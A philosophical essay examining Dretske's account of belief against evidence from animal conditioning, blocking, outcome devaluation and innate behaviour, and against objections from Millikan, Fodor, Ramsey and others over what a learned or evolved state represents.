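This result supports Dretske on an important point, because the rats did not learn to react to a tone that left the probability of shock unchanged and so carried no information about shock. But it does not fit his strict notion of information, which requires a probability of 1. Even for the most frightened group, the probability of a shock during the tone was only 0.4, so by that standard the tone never carried the information that a shock was coming. The rats picked up something closer to Dan Lloyd's looser relation, in which a signal need only change the probability of a condition.

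The strict notion of indication can survive here because Dretske's scheme contains two relations. The rat's internal state C has to indicate the tone, and it may do so with complete reliability. The tone is in turn related to the shock, but the scheme doesn't require that relation to be certain. Yet Rescorla's experiment shows that this second relation explains much of what the rats learned to do. All his rats had an internal state that indicated the tone equally well, but whether that state came to control their behavior depended on how well the tone predicted shock.

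Recent work suggests that animals do not simply compute Rescorla's difference. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian and colleagues taught mice that an odour came before a reward, then began to give extra rewards when that odour was absent. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in anticipation after the odour, as expected from Rescorla's result. When a different odour came before the extra rewards, the mice licked as much as before. Yet in both cases, the extra rewards had reduced the difference between the probability of reward with the first odour and without it. The mice seem to lose confidence in a signal only when extra rewards occur that no other signal predicts. The release of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, followed the same pattern as the licking.

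### Blocking and the Rescorla–Wagner rule

Leon Kamin had already found that signals compete. In experiments published in 1969, he also used rats that pressed a bar for food, and measured fear by a suppression ratio. This is the number of presses during the signal divided by the total during the signal and an equal period just before it. A rat that ignores the signal scores 0.5, and one that stops pressing scores 0.

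One group of rats first had 16 trials in which a noise preceded a shock, then 8 in which a light and the noise came on together before the shock. A control group had only the 8 combined trials. Kamin then tested both groups with the light alone. The control rats had a median ratio of 0.05, so they were very frightened of the light. The rats that had learned about the noise first had a ratio of 0.45, and so showed almost no fear of the light, although both groups had experienced it before a shock 8 times. Kamin called the effect blocking, because the earlier learning about the noise had blocked learning about the light.

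Leon Kamin proposed that animals learn only when a reinforcer surprises them. His rats had already learned to expect a shock when they heard a noise, so when he added a light to the noise, they did not learn to fear the light. In a further experiment he made the shock stronger when he introduced the light, and the rats did learn to fear it.

Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a rule in 1972. On each trial, the strength V of a signal's association with the reinforcer changes by

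ΔV = αβ(λ − V_total).

Here λ is the greatest strength the reinforcer can support, and V_total is the combined strength of all the signals present on the trial. The speed of learning depends on α, which is set by how noticeable the signal is, and β, which is set by the reinforcer. The difference in the brackets measures how surprising the reinforcer is. If the signals present already predict it fully, the difference is 0 and no learning occurs.

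If αβ = 0.3 and λ = 1, a noise with a strength of 0 gains 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3 the first time it precedes a shock. On the second trial the shock is less surprising, so the noise gains 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21 and reaches 0.51. After 16 trials its strength is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.997.

When the light is added, with the same learning speed, V_total is already 0.997, so the light gains only 0.3 × (1 − 0.997), or about 0.001, on the first trial with both signals. After 8 of these trials it has reached roughly 0.002. For the control rats, both signals start at 0. Each gains 0.3 on the first trial, which brings their total to 0.6, and each gains 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.12 on the second. After 8 trials the two signals have split nearly all the available strength equally, so the light is at about 0.5.

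| | Strength of the noise when the light first appears | Strength of the light after 8 trials with both | Kamin's suppression ratio for the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise trained first | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.45 |
| No earlier training | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The rule has no formula for converting associative strength into a suppression ratio, so the last two columns match only in rank order. The rule also explains Kamin's result with a stronger shock. If that shock raises λ to 2, the light gains 0.3 × (2 − 0.997), or about 0.3, on its first trial. Rescorla's contingency result follows if we treat the cage as a signal that is always present. Shocks without the tone strengthen the cage's association, which leaves less for the tone to gain.

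The evidence for blocking is less consistent than its place in textbooks suggests. In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (2016), Maes and colleagues reported fifteen rodent experiments that failed to produce it. Many other laboratories have found blocking, so it probably depends on conditions nobody has fully specified. The rule also works trial by trial, so it doesn't explain why the time between trials should matter. In a preprint first posted in 2023, Burke and colleagues found that mice given a signalled reward every ten minutes learned in about a tenth as many trials as mice given one every minute.

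Blocking is still a useful test of Dretske's claim. Lockery and Stich say that one internal state comes to control behavior because it alone has the right indicator role. In the second stage of Kamin's experiment, two states had that role. One indicated the noise and the other indicated the light, and both conditions reliably preceded the shock. Only the state that indicated the noise controlled the rats' fear, so indicating a condition that goes with reinforcement is evidently not sufficient for recruitment. Lockery and Stich mention blocking among the effects that experimenters have found in *Aplysia* or its close relatives, but they do not discuss this difficulty.

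Dretske need not say that it is sufficient. A spark can explain a fire even though many sparks don't start one. A better answer is that he defines information relative to what the receiver already knows. If a rat has learned that shock always follows the noise, the light gives it no new information about shock, although it would give an untrained rat a good deal. On this reading, we would expect blocking if learning tracks information in Dretske's sense.

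On this account, an explanation of later learning has to mention what the animal has already learned. Whether the state that indicates the light gains a function depends on what other internal states lead the rat to expect. This is not circular, because an animal's first learning doesn't depend on earlier learning. But the simple picture, in which one indicator gains control of one movement by itself, describes at most the beginning of learning.

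### From a link to a belief

Even if indication explains why C came to cause M, the rat might have only a link between them. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, and that the animal stores nothing about the reward itself. A rat that learned this way would press when the light came on without expecting anything to follow. We would not ordinarily explain a person's action by a belief if the person had no idea what the action was for.

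Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this in a study published in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind free. The experimenters then took the lever away and gave the rats an injection that made them ill, some after eating the food they had earned and others after eating the free food. The rats came to refuse whichever food had preceded the illness. When the lever returned, pressing it produced no food, so the rats could not learn anything new by trying it.

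The rats whose earned food had been paired with illness pressed the lever less than the others. A simple link between seeing the lever and pressing it cannot explain this, because the illness had never followed a press and so could not have weakened the link. The rats must have retained some information about which food pressing produced, and combined it with their later experience of that food. Psychologists call an action goal-directed when it depends in this way on the current value of its outcome.

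Further training can remove the dependence. Adams reported in 1982 that rats which had been rewarded with food for 100 presses pressed less once the food made them ill, but that in rats which had been rewarded for 500 presses, pressing had become a habit that continued at much the same rate even though they refused to eat the food.

Signals such as the light can also guide goal-directed behaviour. In 1990 Ruth Colwill and Rescorla trained rats with two signals, two responses and two foods. Each response earned a different food during the first signal, and the pairings were reversed during the second. After the experimenters had made one food unattractive, the rats avoided whichever response had earned that food during the signal now present. Their behaviour during a signal depended on which food each response would bring and whether they still wanted it, so a signal need not push an animal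 towards one fixed movement.

Some researchers draw stronger conclusions from such results than others. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) report that Polack, McConnell and Miller treated changes in pressing that suited an animal's motivation as evidence of goal-directed behaviour, and hence of causal knowledge. Bowers and Timberlake separate what an animal learns about the outcome of its pressing from whether an animal that intervenes by pressing learns the same about a stimulus as its partner does. An animal could use the relation between pressing and food without any general grasp of causes. Devaluation shows that the rat's behaviour depends on the outcome, which involves more than a link from C to M, but it does not show that the rat has a concept of causation.

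Dretske can account for part of this, because his theory includes internal causes other than C. *Explaining Behavior* also gives a role to desires, which are roughly internal states that make a certain outcome rewarding to the animal. If the rat presses only when C occurs together with a desire for that particular food, then destroying the desire will stop the pressing. This fits the rats that had earned 100 rewards, but not those that had earned 500, which kept pressing although they no longer wanted the food.

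The habitual rats are awkward for Dretske because they fit his basic scheme well, yet by the devaluation test their pressing looks less like an action done for a reason than it did earlier in training. If such a rat was trained with the light, C indicates that the light is on and causes pressing because pressing in the light used to bring food. C therefore has the function of indicating that the light is on, and so represents the light. Because C also guides what the rat does, it is a proto-belief by Dretske's definition.

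A study of how habits form complicates the history that Dretske relies on. Greenstreet and colleagues, in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), trained mice to choose between two actions according to the sound they heard. In one region of the brain, dopamine responded to how unexpected the action was, whatever its value, and strengthened links between sounds and actions that the mice kept repeating. The mice could not learn the task from this signal without the more familiar one that depends on reward, but it helped stabilize the links once reward had begun to establish them. If the same is true of the lever-pressing rat, reward explains why C first came to cause pressing, and repetition partly explains why it still does. The fact that C indicates the light would still be part of the explanation, since the rat repeated its presses when the light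 was on, but a link could persist after it stopped being useful without the animal noticing.

A defender of Dretske can reasonably separate a belief about the light from a belief about what pressing does. A driver who stops at a red light from habit, without thinking about collisions or fines, still believes that the light is red. Similarly, the habitual rat might believe that the light is on and lack only a belief about food. But we are confident that the driver has her belief because it could lead to other actions if she wanted other things. She could tell a passenger what colour the light is, or photograph it. Colwill and Rescorla's rats had a little of this flexibility, since the same signal could lead them to either of two responses, but a rat whose C can only make it press has none.

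Dretske holds that the proto-beliefs of simple animals differ from his own belief about the beer mainly in that his belongs to a much richer network. Lockery and Stich reply that the content of a proto-belief is also too coarse, using the example of birds that learn to avoid monarch butterflies. The devaluation experiments give a different reason to doubt that the network's richness is the only difference. More habitual links would give an animal more things to do on more occasions, but none of its states would combine with what it currently wants. To count as a belief, a conditioned state seems to need to combine with current wants, as well as to have the history of recruitment that gave it its function.

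## Why Dretske denies that inborn reactions express beliefs

Many moths of the noctuid family can hear the ultrasonic cries of a hunting bat. Faint cries make the moth turn and fly away, and loud ones make it dive towards the ground. The moth does not have to learn these reactions. As in the trained rat, an internal state C indicates a condition (here, that a bat is close) and causes a movement M that suits it. The arrangement has lasted because moths that had it escaped more bats, so C plausibly has the natural function of indicating bats. Dretske accepts that such a state can represent a bat, but in *Explaining Behavior* he denies that the moth dives because it believes a bat is near.

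His argument has five steps:

1. A state is a belief only if what it means helps to explain what the animal does.
2. What the animal does is a process in which C causes M. So the meaning of C must help to explain why C causes M in this animal.
3. In an inborn reaction, the animal's genes explain why C causes M, and what C has indicated in this animal explains none of it.
4. Natural selection does not fill the gap. It explains why there are animals in which C causes M, but not why this animal is one of them.
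5. Learning does fill it, because reward connects C to M on account of what C indicated in this very animal.

If all five are true, a learned reaction can express a belief and an inborn one cannot, however well it suits the animal's surroundings.

### Meanings that explain nothing

The demand that meaning explain behaviour excludes states that have a meaning but would have the same effects without it. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, uses Dretske's case of an opera singer whose high notes break a glass. The glass would break whatever her words meant. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, imagines a microwave oven that emits energy in pulses that spell "cook" in Morse code. The message does nothing to heat the food. If the contents of beliefs also had no effect on behaviour, it would be a mistake to explain Fred's walk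 to the kitchen by what he believes about the fridge. Richardson notes that some philosophers, including Gabriel Segal and Elliott Sober, are not convinced that a theory of representation has to show that meaning explains behaviour.

Dretske thinks the moth's state C fails this test. C makes this moth dive rather than climb because the moth's genes directed the growth of its nerve cells, and the cells that respond to loud ultrasound ended up driving the muscles in a way that produces a dive. This wiring was in place before the moth heard its first bat. If the local bats had died out while the moth was still a pupa, and only a researcher's loudspeaker now made such sounds, the moth would still dive, even though C would never have indicated a bat in its life.

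In the trained rat, by contrast, reward connected C to pressing because of what C indicated. Rupert quotes Dretske's conclusion that behaviour can plausibly be explained by "facts about what these indicators indicate" only when this kind of learning has taken place.

### Selection and the individual

An obvious reply is that bats do explain the moth's wiring, through their effect on its ancestors. C indicated bats in those ancestors. The ancestors in which C caused a dive survived more often, and this moth has inherited their genes.

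Dretske answers with an analogy from Sober's book *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Suppose a school admits children to a classroom only if they read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children, can read that well. His lessons, or someone reading to him at home, might explain that. Likewise, selection explains why the moths alive today are nearly all divers, while this moth's genes and development explain why it dives. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* defends the same view, citing biologists such as Ernst Mayr and John Maynard Smith. Selection changes how common certain genes are, and so how common certain kinds of development and traits are in the next generation, but on this view it does not produce any individual's traits.

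Karen Neander objected in 1988 that the analogy leaves out how selection builds complex traits. When selection spreads a useful gene, it becomes more likely that an animal will be born with both that gene and a second one that improves on it, whereas admitting Sam to the room does not make another child more likely to learn to read.

This effect can be large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a million moths hatch in each generation, the dive requires two mutations, and the second mutation occurs once in ten million births. If only 100 moths in each generation carry the first mutation, the second will appear in one of them about once in 100,000 generations. If selection has spread the first mutation to the whole population, it will appear about once in ten generations. Neander concludes that selection helps to explain how animals with the complete trait come to exist, and so why an individual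 has it.

Sober replied in 1995 that this does not answer his question. *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection* (Helgeson 2015) states the question exactly as whether selection explains why an organism O has an adaptation, as opposed to that same O existing without it. Sober's example is a pair of organisms that reproduce asexually, one with trait b and the other with trait B. Selection favours b, so the first survives and has an offspring with b. If selection had favoured B, the second would have survived and had an offspring with B, but this would have been a different individual. Selection therefore explains why one offspring exists and the other does not, but not why the offspring that exists has b rather than B.

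Mohan Matthen tested this reasoning on sexual reproduction. Suppose selection has removed most of the animals with one genotype, so a female mates with a male of another genotype. Had selection gone the other way, she would have had a different mate and her offspring would have had different genes. Would that be the same offspring with different genes, or a different animal? Joel Pust pointed out that Sober's side must assume that an individual could not have had different parents, a principle called origin essentialism and associated with Saul Kripke.

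Most participants took this to be a weakness of Sober's position alone, but Helgeson argues that Neander's side has the same problem. Anyone who claims that this moth would have lacked the dive under different selection must say what would make a moth in that other history the same moth. We usually answer such questions by tracing an individual back in time. A runner who thinks she might have finished a half-marathon if she had trained harder is thinking about herself, because she and the imagined runner share a past up to the point where their training differs. This method fails when the two histories separate generations before the animal exists, because no moth in the other history shares any part of the real moth's life. Helgeson concludes that neither side has finished its argument and does not say which is right.

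This leaves Dretske's fourth step unproven but gives some support to the fifth, because explanations by learning do not raise the same problem about identity. If the experimenter had never rewarded pressing in the light, the same rat would be in the box without the habit, just as the same runner might have trained harder. Learning therefore clearly explains why this rat presses when the light comes on, whatever selection explains about individuals.

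Suppose, though, that Neander is right, and what C indicated in the moth's ancestors helps to explain why C makes this moth dive. Dretske can still say that what C has indicated in this moth does not help to explain it. But he then needs a reason why only what C indicated in the animal itself should count. The occurrences of C that explain why the rat presses today are also in the past, and they differ from the ancestral ones mainly in that they took place in the rat's own head.

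Dretske's best argument is that a belief is supposed to give the animal's own reason for acting. If Fred goes to the fridge because he believes there is beer in it, the explanation concerns what Fred has found out about the fridge, not what was useful to his ancestors. The rat and the moth also behave differently when circumstances change. The rat will usually press less if pressing in the light stops bringing food, at least before pressing becomes a habit, whereas the moth will dive in response to loud ultrasound for the rest of its life, even if the sound stops meaning bats. These are good reasons to separate the two cases, but weaker reasons for saying that only the rat can have a belief, because someone could equally say that the moth has a belief it cannot revise.

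### Whether an evolved function is enough

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau do not give the individual's past this special role. On their theories, a state's function can come from the selection of its ancestors as well as from learning, and an evolved function is enough for the state to represent something. One of Millikan's favourite examples is the honeybee's dance, which is largely inborn. A bee that has found nectar dances in a pattern that varies with the direction and distance of the flowers, and other bees fly to the place that the pattern corresponds to. The dance can be wrong, in which case the bees arrive where there is no nectar.

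Millikan also answers the claim that the moth's genes explain its wiring by themselves. We can describe the wiring in isolation, as a set of cells and connections, or by how it relates the moth to its surroundings. Described in the second way, it is the same structure that the moth's ancestors had, and selection preserved it because of that relation. An account of how the wiring normally helps moths has to mention bats.

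Millikan and Dretske disagree less than it may seem, because both think an evolved function can make a state a representation, and Millikan does not count every representation as a belief. She reserves that word for states that an animal can combine with others in inference. She therefore distinguishes the moth's state from a belief by how the animal can use the state, whereas Dretske distinguishes them by how the state came to control the animal's behavior.

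In 1991, Robert Cummins and Daniel Dennett both questioned whether belief requires learning. Kubota (2024), in *ドレツキ意味論の擁護* ("A defence of Dretske's semantics"), takes up their doubt and tries to revise the theory from within. Kubota's example is a pigeon that gets food by pecking a key when a lamp is red. Light from the red lamp affects the pigeon's eyes and brain in much the same way before and after training, up to the state that indicates red. Training changes only what happens after that. Kubota therefore finds it odd to say that training made the pigeon able to believe that the lamp is red. Instead, the pigeon has gained a belief about a rule, that pecking when the lamp is red brings food.

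In Kubota's version, both beliefs get their functions from systems that evolution has given the pigeon. One system forms beliefs about what is in front of the pigeon, and the other adjusts its nervous system to the regularities it meets. The states these systems produce are both systemic representations and beliefs. Some human beliefs need a further source for their functions. No one is born able to recognise a tiger as a tiger, and Kubota suggests that people pass this ability on by talking. Other speakers correct a child who calls the wrong animal a tiger, so a habit of saying "tiger" survives in a community only if it mostly occurs when a tiger is present.

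Dretske could answer that the pigeon's registering of red before training is an experience, and that Kubota has only extended the word "belief" to cover it. This is partly right, but it does not address the rule. After training, the pigeon seems to have information about what pecking achieves, while Dretske's scheme gives it only a state that means red. However, Adams's habitual rats suggest that training does not always leave an animal with a belief about a rule.

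### Chicks, infants and bad food

The moth suits Dretske's argument because few people feel a need to credit it with beliefs. Newly hatched chicks are a harder test. In the 1870s, Douglas Spalding hooded chicks before they had seen anything. Within minutes of having the hoods removed, they followed insects with their eyes and pecked at them accurately. Dretske can explain this behavior much as he explains the moth's, by inherited wiring that links a visual state to a movement.

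Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara published a more difficult case for Dretske in 2011. Their chicks had imprinted on an object, forming the attachment that chicks normally form to their mother, but had never seen one thing hide another. After the object disappeared from view, each chick could choose between two screens, only one of which was large enough to hide the object. The chicks tended to go to that screen. They had never been rewarded for this, so their grasp of what a screen can hide does not seem to have come from recruitment.

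We would naturally say that the chick expects to find the object behind the larger screen. Dretske has to say either that this expectation is not a belief or that it owes enough to learning to count as one. The second answer has some support, since the chick had to learn which object to look for. But the inborn part of the expectation is apparently what makes the search intelligent. The chick also uses that part to get something it wants, whereas the habitual rat presses for food that it will no longer eat. If forced to choose, many of us would say that the chick, rather than the rat, acted on a belief.

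Human infants give similar but less conclusive evidence. Mark Johnson and colleagues reported in 1991 that babies in their first hour of life turned further to follow a moving pattern arranged like a face than one with the same features scrambled. This resembles the moth's reaction, and calling it a belief would explain nothing more. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge. The infants looked longer when the screen appeared to pass through a box behind it than when it stopped at the box. Many psychologists infer that the infants believed the box was still there. But a five-month-old has had months to learn about solid objects, so Dretske can attribute some or all of this to learning, which he cannot do for chicks whose whole visual history the experimenter has controlled.

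Other cases are hard to place because evolution and learning both contribute. According to Timberlake (2001), the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan reported in 1895 that a young chick tasted one cinnabar caterpillar, which is bitter, and afterwards showed avoidance and disgust at the sight of one. One taste is enough because chicks are ready to learn this aversion.

John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed in 1966 how specific such readiness can be. Their rats drank sweetened water from a spout, and each lick set off a flash and a click. Some rats then fell ill from X-rays or a chemical in the water, while others got a shock to the feet. When the experimenters later tested the taste separately from the flash and click, the rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste but still drank plain water accompanied by the flash and click. The shocked rats did the reverse. All the rats had met the same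 signals before being harmed, so what they learned depended on which signals their species connects with which kind of harm. Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues found a difference between species in an experiment published in 1971, in which rats and quail drank water that was both blue and sour and later became ill. The rats learned to avoid sour water, while the quail learned to avoid both sour and blue water, and avoided the blue more strongly.

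These results damage Dretske's argument less than they may seem to. Evolution explains why rats readily connect tastes with illness, but not why one rat avoids sweet water and its sister avoids salty water, if each fell ill after drinking the kind it now avoids. That difference comes from what each rat's taste state indicated before it became ill, which is the kind of fact Dretske's fifth step requires. The same is true of Morgan's chick. As with blocking, a state could indicate the right condition at the right time and still not gain control, since the flash and click preceded illness as regularly as the taste did. But the rat inherited this obstacle, whereas in blocking the obstacle is learned.

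Imprinting raises a different problem. Timberlake describes how Spalding kept chicks from seeing for different lengths of time to find when they were most inclined to attach themselves to their mother. A chick learns during that period which object to follow, and in a laboratory it may learn to follow a box. This is plainly learning, since different chicks come to follow different objects. But the chick follows the box because it saw the box at the right age, not because it was rewarded for following. Dretske's explanation of recruitment relies on the success of the movement, so it does not cover imprinting. He could widen the account to include any process in which what a state indicates explains what it comes to control, but then reward would no longer be part of the definition, and he would have to explain which processes qualify.

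Experience also sustains some inborn reactions. A chick at first pecks at almost any small object, and later mainly at things that have turned out to be food. Its pecking at grain began as instinct but continues partly because it is rewarded. On Rupert's reading, Dretske allows that an indicator can become a belief-like representation if reinforcement maintains its originally innate control over movement. So a chick might peck at grain by instinct at first and later because of a belief, even though its pecks look much the same.

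### Does what a state indicates explain the link?

The argument so far has assumed that meaning helps to explain behaviour at least in learning. Lynne Rudder Baker argued in the 1990s that Dretske cannot show this without circularity. As Richardson explains her objection, Dretske says that C means that the light is on because C has the function of indicating the light, and that C has this function because reward has given it control of pressing. So C's control of pressing explains its meaning. But Dretske also says that C's meaning explains why it controls pressing. Baker thinks he can give up neither claim. Without the second, C's meaning would explain no more than the meaning of the singer's words does. Richardson adds that the circle is easy to miss because Dretske sometimes says that reward recruits C for what it means and sometimes for what it indicates, which are different by his own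 definitions.

Dretske can avoid the circularity by ordering the facts in time. C first indicates the light, and this explains why reward connects C to pressing. C acquires its function, and with it its meaning, only afterwards, so no fact in this sequence explains itself.

The drawback of this answer to Baker is that it explains behaviour by indication, which is not yet meaning. Richardson says that defenders who give this answer are either hedging or have abandoned the claim that meaning explains behaviour. That seems a little harsh. For Dretske, saying that C means that the light is on amounts to saying that C controls a movement because it indicated the light. So someone who explains the rat's pressing by what C means has given a true and useful explanation. Similarly, calling a mark on someone's skin a scar explains why the mark is there, but only because a scar is by definition a mark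 left by a wound. On this account, meaning is not a further force beyond the history that constitutes it.

Richardson accepts Baker's criticism and proposes a repair, which he calls a standby function. An indicator first acquires the function of indicating something, and a second process of recruitment can later give it control of a movement because of that function. This lets meaning come before control, but C must then have got its function from something other than the training that gave it control of pressing. The most likely source is the sensory system C belongs to, in which case the meaning that explains the rat's pressing is systemic. That would save the first step of Dretske's argument but require giving up his view that thoughts get their content from learning.

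Kubota reports a related point from Peter Schulte and Frank Hofmann. For reward to connect C to pecking, C only has to occur while the lamp is red, whether or not it depends on the lamp. Kubota imagines a blindfolded pigeon that happens to feel an itch in its wing every time the lamp turns red. Pecking during the itch would bring food, so the itch would gain control of pecking even though it indicates nothing about the lamp. Schulte and Hofmann conclude that in the ordinary case too, the coincidence in time explains why C becomes connected to pecking, and indication adds nothing to the explanation.

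Kubota appeals to evolution. An itch might coincide with a lamp by luck for an afternoon, but not for thousands of generations in thousands of animals. A system that survives selection on that scale must really have indicated the conditions it responds to. If this is right, it reverses Dretske's view, because selection is better than learning at giving indication something to explain.

Another reply stays closer to Dretske. In a normal pigeon, the state and the red lamp occur together because the state depends on the lamp, and their occurring together explains the wiring. The dependence is therefore part of the explanation, even though luck could have made them occur together. Similarly, the possibility of arson does not show that lightning did not start a fire. The same reply applied to the experiments on sea slug neurons in a dish.

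Gerard O'Brien objects that, once the wiring is in place, causal relations between a state and the world, past or present, may not explain how the state now controls anything. In Dretske's own example of the thermostat, temperature causes changes in the metal strip, but O'Brien argues that the strip can control the furnace because its curvature matches the temperature. If the strip became warm without bending, it would still respond to temperature but would be useless. If its curvature matched the temperature by coincidence, the furnace would still come on at the right times. O'Brien concludes that resemblance between the state and what it represents explains the control, and that Dretske has relied on resemblance without noticing.

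Dretske can grant much of this. He treats past indication as a structuring cause, so it does not have to close the switch; the strip's present shape does that. A manufacturer puts a strip in a thermostat because its bending depends on temperature, and would not choose one that had matched the temperature only by luck. O'Brien is right that the strip must also bend by suitable amounts, so for states that vary by degrees, an orderly correspondence with the world is part of what makes them usable. But a state like the rat's C, which is either present or absent, bears little resemblance to what it indicates.

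Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, asks whether such states function as representations at all. His "job description challenge" is to explain how a physical state serves as a representation in the system that contains it, not just what its content would be. He thinks some theories in cognitive science meet the challenge, such as those in which the brain uses symbols as parts of an internal model. But he calls a state that merely responds to a certain stimulus and passes the effect on a relay circuit or a causal mediator. He considers Dretske's theory the clearest defence of the idea that such a state represents, but thinks it fails.

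Rupert reports an example of Ramsey's in which a man plants a tree to shade his yard. The man exploits a lawful dependence between the tree and the shade and gives the tree a function, but the tree does not represent anything to him. Thermostats and the immune system involve similar dependencies. If the rat's C has only a dependence on the light and a function, Ramsey sees no reason to say that it represents the light.

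Rupert first replies that this reasoning would eliminate far too much. Electrostatic forces help drive the copying of DNA into RNA and also act everywhere else in nature, but it doesn't follow that molecular biology has nothing distinctive to explain with. What matters is how the ordinary materials fit together. Ramsey told Rupert that he hesitated to put his worry this way. His main concern is that a detector in the brain relays effects just as a detector does in something that nobody thinks has representations.

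To meet that concern, Rupert gives three conditions for being a mental representation. The state has to belong to a system whose parts together produce intelligent behaviour. It has to contribute to that behaviour partly through its ability to track something, so that it helps guide actions towards that thing. And its role has to depend on processes distinctive of cognition, which he takes to include learning. His example is the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. These cells help a person see a table, and the person may then put a cup on it or push it against the door to keep out an intruder. No particular movement follows from the cells' activity, so thinking of them as relays between a stimulus and a response is misleading.

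This answer works well for the edge cells. It works less well for the rat whose C controls only one movement and looks much more like a relay. Rupert points out that later chapters of *Explaining Behavior* describe how indicators combine with one another and with desires, and a rat whose light signal works together with its current wants comes closer to meeting the conditions. But Rupert's conditions also make representation depend less on the individual's own learning. They require a state's role to depend on cognitive processes, but they don't require the state to have acquired its function through reward. An inborn detector could meet them if it influenced enough of what the animal does, as the chick's inborn sense of what can hide behind a screen appears to do.

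## What exactly a conditioned animal's state represents

Even if Dretske is right that reward gave the rat's state C the function of indicating something, that doesn't settle what C is supposed to indicate. C depends on the light being on and on a pattern of stimulation in the rat's eye, and during training it occurred when a press would bring food. Suppose the light comes on while the lever is disconnected. C is then true if it means that the light is on, but false if it means that a press will bring food. We can't use a theory to determine when the rat is mistaken unless the theory specifies which of these conditions is C's content.

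Function is supposed to determine what the internal state C represents, out of all the things it indicates, but Lockery and Stich argue that the history that gave C control over the movement does not single out one of them.

### Monarchs and viceroys

Lockery and Stich take their example from Dretske. Monarch butterflies store a noxious substance from the milkweed they feed on, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. The viceroy has evolved to look like a monarch but, in the example, tastes fine. (David Ritland and Lincoln Brower reported in 1991 that birds find real viceroys distasteful too, but the argument needs only some harmless lookalike.) Lockery and Stich add that a few monarchs have failed to store the substance. Their bird has eaten some harmless butterflies of both species, and enough noxious ones to learn. Now, whenever it sees any of these butterflies, a state C occurs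 in its brain and makes it turn away.

Of 100 hypothetical encounters that set off C, 60 are with noxious monarchs, 20 with harmless monarchs and 20 with viceroys. How often the bird is wrong depends on what C means.

| If C means that the butterfly is … | C is true | C is false |
|---|---|---|
| a noxious monarch | 60 times | 40 times |
| a monarch | 80 times | 20 times |
| a monarch or a viceroy | 100 times | never |

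By Dretske's strict 1981 standard, C indicates only the last of these conditions, because only the last has a probability of 1 when C occurs. Lockery and Stich require only a strong correlation, and assume that C indicates all three.

Dretske's rule in *Explaining Behavior* is that C gets the function of indicating F, rather than the other things it indicates, if its indicating F explains why it causes the movement. The bird learned to turn away because of the noxious monarchs, so by this rule C should mean noxious monarchs, and it is false 40 times. Lockery and Stich use the rat to argue that this content is too narrow. If pressing in the light now brings food only half the time, the flashes on which it brings food correspond to the noxious monarchs, so C should represent only those flashes and be false on all the others. But surely the rat has learned about every flash of the light. Otherwise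 it is hard to see why it keeps pressing when no food comes, since its visual system could not distinguish the flashes on which pressing brings food from the others.

The same reasoning widens the content of the bird's state. Noxious monarchs, harmless monarchs and viceroys all look the same to the bird, so C should represent all three. Lockery and Stich see no point at which this widening should stop. If C's content includes whatever triggers it, the bird can never be wrong, and C does not represent anything in Dretske's sense.

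This last step overlooks a possibility. The rat's C can mean, for every flash, that the light is on, and still be false when a fault in the eye produces it in the dark. In the same way, the bird's C might mean that an orange-and-black butterfly of a certain pattern is in view. It would then be true in all 100 encounters but false if a dead leaf set it off, since leaves played no part in connecting C with turning away. As in Rescorla's experiment, two relations are involved. C depends on the wing pattern, and the pattern usually goes with a bad taste. The first relation supplies C's content, but Lockery and Stich treat the second as an alternative source of it.

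Allowing for error in this way means that a bird that avoids a viceroy makes no mistake. C also captures much less than Fred believes when he takes an insect to be a monarch, a belief that is false if the insect is a viceroy. Lockery and Stich also point out that people have beliefs about things they can't reliably identify. Fred may believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond, although he couldn't tell a diamond from a good fake. No state of Fred's indicates diamonds, so conditioning could not have given him a state with the function of indicating them. This seems to me a more serious problem for Dretske than the viceroys, because to solve it he would have to bring in Fred's other beliefs, or the jeweller's, and neither is part of the conditioning scheme.

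### The frog and the bacterium

Inborn reactions raise the same question. A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark things that move past it. In a pond these are nearly always insects, but the frog will also snap at an airgun pellet. If the cells that control the snap represent whatever sets them off, they represent "fly or pellet", and a frog that swallows a pellet has made no error. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins explains how it arises for what Fodor calls the crude causal theory, which holds that a mental symbol stands for whatever reliably causes it. On that theory, someone who systematically takes shrews for mice has a symbol that means "mouse or shrew", so applying it to a shrew is not an error.

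According to *Representation Re-construed*, a defence of the way cognitive scientists talk about representation, Dretske's 1988 theory avoids the problem because it requires the state to benefit the animal because of what the state depends on. Pellets never fed a frog, so this requirement rules them out. But it does not settle whether the state represents an insect, food or a small dark moving thing, since all three were present nearly every time a snap fed one of the frog's ancestors.

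Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, turns this into an objection to any appeal to selection. He argues that a mechanism selected for catching flies is not thereby selected for catching "ambient black nuisances", even if every fly in that part of the woods is a nuisance and every nuisance is a fly. "Selected for" is like "believes that" in that we can't swap one description for another just because both fit the same things. The frogs that caught flies were the same frogs that caught nuisances, so we can't tell which description is right by counting survivors.

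A biologist could reply that selection for food is less mysterious than Fodor suggests. Flies fed the frogs because they contain protein, and a black pebble would not have fed them. But the flies' blackness and movement also had effects. They explain why the frog snapped, while the protein explains why snapping benefited it. The frogs' history includes both kinds of property, as does the bird's history with the butterflies.

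Chediak (2014), in *Representação e contexto*, quotes Dretske's description of flies that can choose between a sugar of no nutritional value to them and a substance that would nourish them. They always choose the sugar, and starve. If the fly's taste state means "food", it is false every time the fly eats the sugar, whereas if it means "sugar", it is true every time.

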